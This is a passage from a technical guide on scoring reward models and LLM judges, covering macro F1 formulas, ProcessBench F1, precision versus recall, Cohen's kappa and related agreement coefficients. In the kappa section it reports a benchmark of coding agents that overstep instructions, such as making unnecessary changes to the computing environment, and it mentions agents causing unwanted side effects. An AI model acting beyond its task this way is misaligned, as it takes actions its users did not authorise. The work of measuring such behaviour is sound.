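In the 1,000-answer example, the two formulas give 0.7606 and 0.7611, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second formula never gives a lower result than the first, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The gap is widest when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse, which happens when a model strongly favours one verdict.

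One of their matrices can serve as a reward-model example. Suppose that 100 of 10,200 answers are unacceptable, and a model flags 10,100 answers, including all 100 unacceptable ones, and passes the other 100. It is right on 200 answers, an accuracy of 2%. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.0099 for the unacceptable class, and recall is 0.0099 and precision is 1 for the acceptable class. Each class has an F1 of 0.0196, so the first formula gives 0.0196. The second formula combines a mean precision of 0.505 with a mean recall of 0.505 and gives 0.505, a middling score for a model that wrongly flags almost every acceptable answer.

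Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the per-class F1 scores. They generated 1,000 random datasets with a 95-to-5 split between two classes and scored random guessing on each with both macro F1 formulas. The typical (root mean square) difference between the two scores was 0.13, and the two rankings of the results correlated at only 0.69.

A reader can often work out which formula a paper used, because the second one gives exactly the harmonic mean of the published macro precision and macro recall. The macro F1 scores in *FairJudge* don't match that mean, so they use the first formula. The choice of formula changes the ranking of two poor judges on the human-labelled test set. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a macro F1 of 29.0 and the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B has 28.3, but recalculating with the second formula raises the scores to 39.7 and 42.4, which puts the larger model ahead.

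Papers rarely give readers enough information to avoid this problem. Opitz examined the overview papers of 42 classification contests from five years of SemEval, an annual language processing competition. Only 23.8% stated a formula for their measure, and 10.9% gave a sensible argument for choosing it. Almost three quarters gave either no argument or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Macro F1 was the most common measure, and Opitz sometimes could not tell which version the organisers had used. The confusion affected at least one team in 2023, which developed its system with one version and later learned that the organisers scored it with the other.

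### Errors, base rates and chance

Opitz also compares the measures by their mathematical properties. A monotonic measure never rises when the model makes another error and never falls when the model gives another correct verdict. A measure is independent of base rates if it stays the same when one class becomes more common but the model's behaviour within each class does not change. A measure is corrected for chance if verdicts that ignore the content of the answers get a known score, or at least cannot exceed a known limit, whatever the base rates.

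| Measure | Monotonic | Independent of base rates | Score of random verdicts, n classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, micro F1 | Yes | No | No fixed limit |
| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | 1/n |
| Macro precision | Yes | No | 1/n |
| Macro F1, mean of F1 scores | Yes | No | At most 1/n |
| Macro F1, second formula | Yes | No | 1/n |
| Weighted F1 | No | No | No fixed limit |
| Cohen's kappa | No | No | 0 |

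Weighted F1 is the only measure in the table with none of the three properties. It can even rise when a judge makes another error. For example, if a judge accepts all 20 answers in a set and people accept only 10 of them, its F1 is 0.667 for acceptable answers and 0 for unacceptable ones, so its weighted F1 is 0.333. If the set then gains one more acceptable answer, which the judge wrongly rejects, accuracy falls from 50% to 47.6%, but weighted F1 rises to 0.338 because the new answer shifts weight towards the class with the higher F1. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

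Base rates have a much larger effect in practice. The table below uses the same model as the 1,000-answer example and changes only the share of unacceptable answers. In every column, the model catches 60% of the unacceptable answers and wrongly flags 5.6% of the acceptable ones.

| Share of answers that are unacceptable | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.772 |
| Precision, unacceptable class | 0.098 | 0.545 | 0.915 |
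| F1, unacceptable class | 0.169 | 0.571 | 0.725 |
| Macro F1 | 0.569 | 0.761 | 0.765 |
| Macro recall | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

A developer who tests this model on a balanced dataset will find that more than nine in ten of its flags are correct. If only 1% of answers in actual use are unacceptable, fewer than one in ten of the same model's flags will be correct, because there are far more acceptable answers for it to flag by mistake. Its accuracy will nevertheless be higher in actual use than on the balanced dataset.

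Opitz points out that recall can be carried over to a new setting, while precision cannot. The expected precision is

precision = recall × base rate / share of answers the model flags

With a recall of 0.60, a base rate of 1% and flags on 6.1% of answers, this gives a precision of 0.098, as in the table. The developer can measure the share of flagged answers without new human labels, and so needs to estimate only the new base rate. The calculation assumes unacceptable answers in the new setting are about as easy to recognise as those in the test. If they are harder to recognise, recall will fall as well.

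With two classes, a model that guesses at random has an expected macro recall of 0.5, however often it flags. Its macro F1 depends on how often it flags, and reaches 0.5 if it flags as often as people do. If people flag 10% of items, macro F1 is 0.474 for a model that never flags and 0.091 for one that always does. A macro F1 of 0.5 on a two-class task is therefore no better than guessing, although many readers will take it for a middling score. Guessing has an expected kappa of 0, which is easier to remember.

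These differences can change which system ranks first. In a 2017 SemEval contest on classifying the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked systems by macro recall and declared two joint winners. The system with the highest accuracy came fifth. Its recall was the most even across the three classes among the top five systems, ranging from 64% to 70%, whereas one winner's recall ranged from 51% to 88%.

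### The F1 score in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a well-known benchmark for reward models on mathematics, uses the name F1 for yet another measure. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, experts marked the earliest wrong step or recorded that there was none. The models tested must do the same. They are LLM judges and process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole.

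Zheng and colleagues calculate one accuracy on the solutions that contain an error and another on the solutions that don't. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 (ProcessBench) = 2 × accuracy on erroneous × accuracy on correct / (sum of the two accuracies)

Each accuracy is the share of correct results among items with a given human label, so both are similar to recall, and the formula doesn't use precision. The accuracy on erroneous solutions is stricter than ordinary recall, because a model that detects an error but identifies the wrong step gets no credit. Without the requirement to locate the error, the formula would give 0.734 for the 1,000-answer example (the harmonic mean of 0.600 and 0.944), while the usual F1 of the unacceptable class is 0.571.

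The harmonic mean penalises models that give one verdict too often. On the easiest part of the benchmark, school-level problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its ordinary accuracy was about 56%, but its ProcessBench F1 was 26.8. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite fault, locating 42.5% of the errors but accepting only 7.8% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 13.1.

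This score has a clear advantage over the usual F1 when the share of solutions with errors varies. That share is 52% for GSM8K and 76% for Omni-MATH, which supplies the benchmark with olympiad-level problems. If the task were only to say whether a solution contains an error, a judge that marked every solution as wrong would get a usual F1 of 0.86 on the Omni-MATH part. It would get 0 under the ProcessBench formula because it would accept no correct solution.

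Two models from Skywork output a score for each step, so Zheng and colleagues had to choose a threshold. They used the one that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder problems. Tuning it on the test items would have raised the larger model's F1 on OlympiadBench from 22.9 to 27.1.

*MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about images and text, incorrectly describes the ProcessBench measure as the F1 of the negative class. Its own "RM-Score" is macro F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the negative and positive classes.

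### When precision matters more than recall

Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how the verdict is used. Precision matters most when a reward model selects training data. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) evaluated judges of web agents, language models that operate a browser to carry out a user's request. Experts labelled 1,302 trajectories, the step-by-step records of the agents' attempts, as successful or not, and the judges had to predict the label, with "successful" as the positive class.

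Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure. If a developer fine-tunes an agent on the trajectories a judge accepted, each false positive becomes a bad example for the agent to imitate. A false negative only removes a good example, and the developer can generate more. In reinforcement learning, a false positive rewards the agent for a failure. Low recall still wastes computation, because the judge rejects many successful trajectories.

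| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Successes counted per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 140 |
| NNetNav judge | 52.5 | 82.4 | 64.1 | 157 |

The GPT-4o judge had the highest precision of the 12 LLM judges, but 30% of the trajectories it accepted were failures. The rules that came with the web benchmarks were more precise but missed almost half of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the right park. The GPT-4o judge's F1 is almost nine points higher than that of the rules, but the rules are better for a developer who wants clean training data, because a smaller share of the trajectories they accept are failures.

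The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of successes an evaluator counts divided by the true number. This ratio explains why the evaluators gave different success rates for the same agents. Experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks in the WebArena benchmark, but the rate was 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 25.6% according to the rules. An evaluator used to estimate a success rate should have similar precision and recall, so that its false positives and false negatives cancel out.

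Newer judges do better, although precision is hard to compare across different test sets. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 trajectories of agents that operate smartphone apps, 53% of them successful. In one test, six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini, voted on whether each trajectory was successful. Accepting trajectories with at least three votes gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. Out of 1,000 such trajectories, the three-vote rule would accept about 493 successes and 55 failures, and the five-vote rule about 356 successes and 18 failures.

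Wang, Gu and colleagues then trained an agent with different judges providing the reward. Two judges, based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, both had an accuracy of 88.8%. The GPT-5.2 judge had a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 75.6%, against 80.2% and 93.6% for the Qwen judge. The agent trained with the GPT-5.2 judge reached a success rate of 42.6% on the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent trained with the Qwen judge. This supports the argument for precision only weakly, because the comparison uses the best point in each training run, and at the end of training the two agents were level on the full set of tasks.

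High precision alone is not enough for ranking agents. Across 30 combinations of judging method and language model, Wang, Gu and colleagues found no correlation (0.00) between a judge's precision and how well it reproduced the human ranking of agents. The correlation was 0.74 for recall and 0.90 for F1. A strict judge can be right about nearly everything it accepts and still miss so many successes that it ranks the agents in the wrong order.

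Recall should take priority over precision when missing an item does much more harm than a false alarm. This is usually true of a screen for dangerous answers, if a person or a slower model checks whatever it flags. It is also true when successes are rare. If an agent solves a difficult task once in 200 attempts and the judge rejects that attempt, the agent has no success to learn from. One hard screening task in AgentRewardBench is to detect whether an agent caused unwanted side effects. One version of a judge based on GPT-4o mini found 76.4% of the trajectories with side effects, but only 7.2% of its flags were right. Despite its F1 of 13.2, it could still save some work as a first filter before human review, depending on how many trajectories it flags.

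The advice to favour precision for training data applies to the class the developer keeps. In the 1,000-answer example, the positive class is "unacceptable", and a developer who trains on the unflagged answers keeps 890, of which 40 (4.5%) are bad. A lower threshold for flagging might catch 90 of the 100 unacceptable answers but wrongly flag 300 acceptable ones. For the unacceptable class, precision would fall from 0.545 to 0.231 and F1 from 0.571 to 0.367. Overall accuracy would fall from 0.91 to 0.69. But the developer would then keep 610 answers, of which 10 (1.6%) are bad, so precision for the acceptable class would rise from 0.955 to 0.984. If the developer can easily generate more answers, the setting with the worse F1 yields the better training set.

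## Cohen's kappa and its dependence on base rates

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far a reward model's agreement with human labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often choose it because accuracy can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. But κ also depends on base rates, so a model with the same error rates on two datasets can have a κ of 0.54 on one and 0.15 on the other.

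### Agreement beyond chance

The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which equals accuracy when a model's verdicts are compared with human labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the gain in agreement over chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible gain. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

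The chance model behind p_e assumes that each rater keeps their own label frequencies but hands out the labels without looking at the answers. In the 1,000-answer example, people judged 100 answers unacceptable and the model flagged 110. If someone shuffled the 110 flags at random, about 11 would land on unacceptable answers, and about 801 of the 900 acceptable answers would stay unflagged. Chance would therefore produce agreement on 812 answers:

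p_e = 0.10 × 0.11 + 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.812

The model actually agreed with people on 910 answers, so it gained 98 of the 188 that chance left open:

κ = (0.910 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.098 / 0.188 = 0.52

With more classes, the calculation multiplies the two raters' shares for each class and adds up the products.

Chance agreement is often higher than people expect. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* discusses a panel of doctors who reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases, but two doctors who each answered "appropriate" at random 80% of the time would have agreed on 68%. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a more extreme case, in which 95% of items belong to one class. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of items do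 slightly worse than chance.

Random guessing has an expected κ of 0 regardless of the base rates or the number of classes, a property Opitz calls complete chance correction. But a model with a positive κ isn't necessarily more accurate than one that always gives the most common verdict.

Jacob Cohen introduced κ in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters who sort items into unordered categories (Banerjee et al., *Beyond kappa*, 1999). The raters might be two clinicians diagnosing the same patients, with neither one's diagnoses taken as correct. The formula treats both raters the same way, so swapping the model's labels with the human labels leaves κ unchanged. A κ of 0.52 therefore can't show whether a model flags too many items or too few.

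### The same model at other base rates

The table below again keeps the example model's error rates fixed and changes only the share of unacceptable answers.

| Share of answers that are unacceptable | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (p_o) | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.772 | 0.634 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.930 | 0.812 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| κ | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

With two classes and a base rate b, the gain over chance is

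p_o − p_e = 2 × b × (1 − b) × (recall − false positive rate)

The last factor, Youden's J, is 0.544 in every column. But 2b(1 − b) falls from 0.5 at a base rate of 50% to 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. The largest possible improvement over chance, 1 − p_e, shrinks more slowly, because the model still flags 6.1% of answers when only 1% are unacceptable. At that base rate, the model's agreement exceeds chance by 0.011 out of a possible 0.070. At a base rate of 50%, κ equals recall minus the false positive rate.

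The low κ at a 1% base rate reflects a real weakness, because the model raises many false alarms. The estimate is also imprecise, since a set of 1,000 answers would contain only ten unacceptable ones. If the model had caught eight of them instead of six, κ would be 0.21, and if it had caught four, κ would be 0.10.

Accuracy is highest in the column where κ is lowest. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made this pattern famous with a 1990 paper on the paradox of "high agreement but low kappa". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* illustrates it by plotting κ against the base rate for two raters whose sensitivity and specificity (their recall on each of the two classes) are the same. In every scenario, the paradox became visible once the more common class made up over 60% of items. κ can also fall further at one extreme of the base rate than at the other. The example model recognises acceptable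 answers much better than unacceptable ones, so its κ is 0.52 when 10% of answers are unacceptable but only 0.21 when 90% are.

*Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* summarises a second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described, in which unbalanced label totals can produce a higher κ than more balanced ones. Suppose that people reject 20 of 100 answers, and two judges each agree with them on 70. Judge A also rejects 20 answers, of which people rejected 5. Judge B rejects 50, including all 20 that people rejected. Chance agreement is 0.68 for judge A and 0.50 for judge B, so κ is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. Judge B gets the higher κ although its rejection rate is far from the human one. This is reasonable if the aim is to find bad answers, because judge A misses three quarters of them, but it seems odd if the aim is for two raters to use a label equally often.

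### High agreement and negative kappa in a 2026 benchmark

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by installing software that the task didn't require. LLM judges read the agents' run logs and flagged some types of violation. To check the judges, three annotators labelled 200 runs and settled each label by majority vote. The results for unnecessary changes to the computing environment were as follows.

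| Judge | Agreement with annotators | κ | False alarms (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 51 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to the paradox, because violations were so rare that chance agreement was close to 1. The last column of the table is inferred from the published percentages and rounded κ values, which fit only one set of counts if all three judges saw the same 200 runs and violations were the rare class. In those counts, the annotators found one violation, and no judge flagged that run. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on 99.5% of runs.

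So the high agreement rates are no evidence that the judges can detect violations, and the negative κ values are only weak evidence of failure, because one violation is too few to estimate recall. If Gemini had flagged the one run with a violation as well as raising its 14 false alarms, its recall would have been perfect but its κ only 0.12. κ also doesn't distinguish the three judges, although DeepSeek raised 17 times as many false alarms as Claude.

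The counts are more informative than either statistic. Gemini flagged 7% of the sample, and the annotators confirmed none of those flags. Do and colleagues still chose Gemini as their main judge because its average agreement was high, and they based their reported violation rates, which reach 53% for one agent, on its flags. That 53% figure needs more human checking regardless of the value of κ.

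κ was more useful on another question, whether an agent had read the right files. Gemini agreed with the annotators on 96.5% of runs, with a κ of 0.85. Claude agreed on 85.0%, which sounds respectable, but its κ was 0.08. Gemini's figures imply that roughly one run in seven belonged to the rarer class, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have reached about 86%.

### Opposite responses to skewed labels

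Researchers disagree about whether κ suits skewed labels. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) chose κ over F1 because they expected mostly negative verdicts and considered κ robust to class imbalance. They tested whether LLM judges could assess chatbot replies to messages that described delusions or hallucinations. Each judge assessed 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, for a total of 448 judgments. Measured against labels that two people had agreed on, κ was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three.

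κ is certainly better than the F1 of the common class, which is high even for a model that never flags anything. Its advantage over the F1 of the rare class is much smaller. For two classes, κ can be written as

κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

When true negatives (TN) far outnumber the other three counts, κ is close to the F1 of the rare class, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), because the terms without TN in the formula for κ become negligible and TN cancels from the rest. For the example model, κ is 0.52 and F1 is 0.57 when 10% of answers are unacceptable, and they fall to 0.15 and 0.17 when 1% are. Replacing this F1 with κ therefore does little to remove the influence of the base rate.

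Base rates also complicate comparisons between criteria. Reese and colleagues found a κ of 1.00 between Gemini and the human labels on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 between the three-judge vote and the human labels on whether a reply embellished a delusion. They plausibly suggest that embellishment is harder to define, but if it was also rare, κ would have been lower even with equal error rates.

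A single κ over several criteria can instead be too high. Suppose people answer "yes" to one criterion for 90 of 100 replies, and to another for only 10 of 100. A judge that always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second agrees with people 90% of the time on each criterion, with a κ of 0 on each. If an evaluator pools the 200 judgments, both the people and the judge answer "yes" half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.5 and κ rises to 0.80, even though the judge gives each criterion its usual answer regardless of the reply. Separate κ values for each criterion, which Reese and colleagues also report, guard against this.

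Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of κ because κ falls sharply when labels are skewed. They studied whether LLM judges favour answers that merely look well cited, and needed pairs of answers that were equally good apart from their citations. Two people checked 200 natural pairs and agreed on 92.0% of them, giving a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918.

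Both annotators called 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent. If their 16 disagreements were all between "equivalent" and some other label, κ would have been about 0.1 or slightly less. This would have been misleading, because Zhao, Wang and Chen wanted to show that the pairs were equivalent, and the 183 joint verdicts are direct evidence of that. The AC1 of 0.918 would be equally misleading if it were used to show that the annotators could recognise unequal answers, because they agreed on only one of the 17 pairs that at least one of them gave a label other than "equivalent".

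The two papers differ partly because they use agreement for different purposes. A κ close to zero is a useful warning if a judge has to find rare failures. It matters less if the aim is to confirm that nearly all items in a set belong to one class.

### Chance correction when the labels are the truth

Collot and colleagues reject κ for choosing LLM judges because such coefficients measure whether two annotators are consistent, while a judge should be accurate against the truth. They argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. They add that κ can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well.

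Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) answer the first point in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*. They note that weather forecasters use the same formula, which they call the Heidke skill score, to measure accuracy corrected for chance. Chance matters even when the truth is known, because forecasters who have learned whether it rained still need to know whether a forecast beats guessing.

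Their experiment tested whether language models could replace one of four people who had labelled 263 comments about computer code. The labels were nine yes/no codes, such as whether a comment mentioned a line number. Most codes apply to few comments, so a model can often be right just by answering no. GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 0.74 but an average κ of only 0.26. The best model, Qwen3-Max, reached 0.86 and 0.61. With one version of the prompt, GPT-5 marked the code for variable names as present in every comment. Giving the same answer every time results in a κ of zero, however common the code is.

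The other reply to Collot and colleagues, from Camporese and colleagues, is that human annotators make mistakes and disagree, and that a model should not have to meet a higher standard than the person it replaces. This makes the symmetry of κ more natural, since the model and the annotator are both fallible raters. But κ does not correct the labels, so if a person wrongly accepts an answer and the model rejects it, the disagreement counts against the model under κ just as it does under accuracy. Artstein and Poesio point out that good agreement cannot guarantee validity either, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

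The objection about rare classes is stronger. Collot and colleagues' safety judge caught 63 of 83 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while a rival judge caught 47 and raised 69. κ is 0.38 for the first judge and 0.42 for the rival. On a balanced dataset, the same error rates would give 0.61 and 0.49, which reverses the order. The judge a developer chooses by κ therefore depends partly on the mix of answers in the test set. This is acceptable if the mix will be the same in use, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong choice.

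### Other coefficients

Several coefficients keep the form (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) but calculate chance agreement, p_e, differently, while others measure disagreement or correlation. The table shows their values for the example model at three base rates. The last column shows their values for a useless model that never flags any answer, when 10% of answers are unacceptable.

| Coefficient | 50% unacceptable | 10% | 1% | Never flags (10%) |
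|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for comparison | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Randolph's kappa, PABAK | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 | Undefined |

**Scott's pi** calculates chance agreement as if both raters drew labels at random from one shared distribution, estimated by pooling all their labels. In the 1,000-answer example, 210 of the 2,000 labels are "unacceptable", so p_e is 0.105² + 0.895², again about 0.812. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than κ, and that the two are equal when the raters' label frequencies match. For the judge that rejected 50 answers when people rejected 20, pi is 0.34 and κ is 0.40.

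**Fleiss' kappa** extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two of three raters accept an answer and one rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer contributes 1/3. The paradox remains because high chance agreement lowers every kappa-like measure, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains. Adding a model to a group of annotators and computing Fleiss' kappa is also a poor way to test the model. With three people and one model, half of the six pairs contain only people, so a high value may mostly reflect agreement among the people.

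**Krippendorff's alpha** is calculated as alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.090/0.188 ≈ 0.52. For two raters and unordered classes, alpha equals Scott's pi apart from a small correction for sample size. Alpha can also handle any number of raters and items that some raters skipped, and it can weight disagreements by size. Artstein and Poesio consider such weighted coefficients more suitable for many annotation tasks, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

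Cohen introduced **weighted kappa** in *Weighted kappa* (1968). It gives partial credit for near misses, which makes it useful for ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. The penalty is usually the distance between the two grades (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

Suppose people grade 100 answers from 1 to 3, giving 35 answers a 1, 30 a 2 and 35 a 3. Judges C and D have the same distribution of grades, and each matches the human grade on 80 answers. On the other 20, C is always one grade off and D is always two grades off.

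| | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C (one grade off) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Judge D (two grades off) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

For judge C with linear weights, the average observed penalty is 0.20 and the expected one is 0.91, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.91 = 0.78. Ordinary kappa does not distinguish between the judges. Weighted kappa depends considerably on the weights, so a published value means little unless the paper states them. Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa also penalises a judge that is consistently one grade too generous.

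**Randolph's kappa** assumes that random raters choose every class equally often, so p_e is 1/k for k classes. For two raters, it equals an older coefficient called S. With two classes, it also equals **PABAK**, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, which is 2 × accuracy − 1. PABAK therefore ranks judges on the same two-class dataset exactly as accuracy does. It gives 0.80 to the model that never flags anything, and would give it 0.98 if only 1% of answers were unacceptable. Randolph's kappa also depends on how many classes the instructions allow, even if nobody uses some of them. If the annotators and the model in the 1,000-answer example had also been able to answer "can't tell" but never did, Randolph's kappa would rise from 0.82 to 0.87. Artstein and Poesio make the same criticism of S.

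**Gwet's AC1** starts from the objection that raters don't guess on every item, so their overall label frequencies are a poor guide to chance agreement. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet holds that chance agreement should not exceed 0.5. For two classes, AC1 uses

p_e = 2 × m × (1 − m)

where m is the average share of items that the two raters put in one of the classes. In the example, m is 0.105 and p_e is 0.188. This equals the disagreement that Scott's pi expects by chance, so chance agreement falls as labels become more skewed, where with κ and pi it rises. A version called AC2 handles ordered ratings.

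*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports that AC1 stays close to the raw agreement even when the raters agree on only one of the two classes. This may be appropriate for two doctors who correctly agree that almost all of their patients are healthy, but it can hide a reward model's complete failure to detect unacceptable answers. A model that never flags anything agrees with people only on acceptable answers, yet its AC1 of 0.890 is slightly higher than the example model's 0.889. When 1% of answers are unacceptable, the model that never flags anything scores 0.990 and the example model scores 0.937.

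**The Matthews coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts when both are coded as 0 and 1. For two classes, its formula is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is closely related to κ. Both divide the covariance between the model's verdicts and people's verdicts by a mean of b(1 − f) and f(1 − b), where b is the base rate and f is the share of answers the model flags. κ uses the arithmetic mean and the Matthews coefficient uses the geometric mean. The Matthews coefficient is therefore never closer to zero than κ, and the two are equal when the model flags as many answers as people do. At a base rate of 1%, the example model flags six times too many answers, and its Matthews coefficient is 0.23, while its κ is 0.15. Excessive flagging thus lowers the Matthews coefficient less than κ, but the Matthews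 coefficient still falls sharply when a class becomes rare. It is undefined if the model gives every answer the same verdict, although software often returns 0.

### The Landis–Koch bands

Many papers describe κ in words using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 count as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and above 0.80 as almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered these boundaries as a convention and gave no evidence for them.

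The verbal label for a model's kappa can change with the dataset even when the model's error rates stay the same. The example model's agreement is "moderate" when 50%, 10% or 5% of answers are unacceptable, "fair" at 3% (κ = 0.32) and "slight" at 1%.

How accurate a model must be to reach "substantial" agreement also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a model catches every unacceptable answer. On a balanced dataset, it could wrongly flag 39% of the acceptable answers and still reach the required κ of 0.61. If only 1% of answers are unacceptable, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1.3% of the acceptable ones.

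Some researchers nevertheless base decisions on these bands. Camporese and colleagues used them as thresholds for replacing a human annotator, taking "substantial" to mean that a model's labels are close to a person's in practice. Qwen3-Max barely reached that threshold with an average κ of 0.61, but its values for individual codes ranged from 0.79 for mentions of variable names to 0.42 for line numbers. Camporese and colleagues concluded that none of the models could reliably replace a person. Reese and colleagues apply the bands inconsistently, describing the κ of 0.80 between their two human raters as "almost perfect" in one passage and "substantial" in another.

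The bands are even less suitable for other coefficients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of one personality disorder had a κ of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against applying the scale to AC1. At a base rate of 1%, the example model's agreement with people would be "slight" by κ and "almost perfect" by AC1.

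## Preference pairs with and without ties

Preference pairs mostly avoid the problem that base rates cause for Cohen's kappa (κ), because when the answers are in random order, the first is better about half the time. κ is then accuracy on a different scale. Ties bring the problem back, since annotators may call almost none or almost all of the pairs ties, depending on what they are asked. Accuracy also depends on how ties are scored. In an example below, the same verdicts score 56% under one rule and 82% under another.

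### Kappa on balanced pairs

Suppose people prefer the first answer in exactly half the pairs, and a reward model prefers it in a share f of them. Chance agreement is

p_e = 0.5 × f + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.5

The value of f cancels out, so chance agreement is 0.5 even for a model that always picks the first answer. The formula for κ then simplifies to

κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × accuracy − 1

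For balanced pairs, an accuracy of 70% always gives a κ of 0.40, and 85% always gives 0.70, so a paper that reports both accuracy and κ reports the same result twice. Macro recall also equals accuracy, because each of the two recalls covers half the pairs.

The equivalence still nearly holds when the pairs are slightly unbalanced. If people prefer the first answer in a share b of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 + 2 × (b − 0.5) × (f − 0.5). When b and f are both 0.6, chance agreement is 0.52, and an accuracy of 70% gives a κ of 0.375 instead of 0.40. Imbalances of this size occur in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark for LLM judges (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), where annotators who chose a winner picked the first answer 58% to 64% of the time on four of the five criteria.

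### Position bias in the two recalls

Accuracy and κ can both hide position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In the following invented example, an LLM judge compares 100 balanced pairs and leans towards the first answer.

| | Judge: first better | Judge: second better | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: first better** | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| **Human: second better** | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

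The judge is right on 70 pairs, so its accuracy is 0.70 and its κ is 0.40. A judge with a recall of 0.70 in both rows would have the same accuracy and κ but no position bias.

Macro F1 differs between the two judges, but only slightly. The biased judge picks the first answer 70 times, so F1 is 2 × 45 / (50 + 70) = 0.75 for "first better" and 2 × 25 / (50 + 30) = 0.625 for "second better". The mean is 0.69, against 0.70 for the unbiased judge. For balanced pairs in general,

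macro F1 = (a − h²) / (1 − h²)

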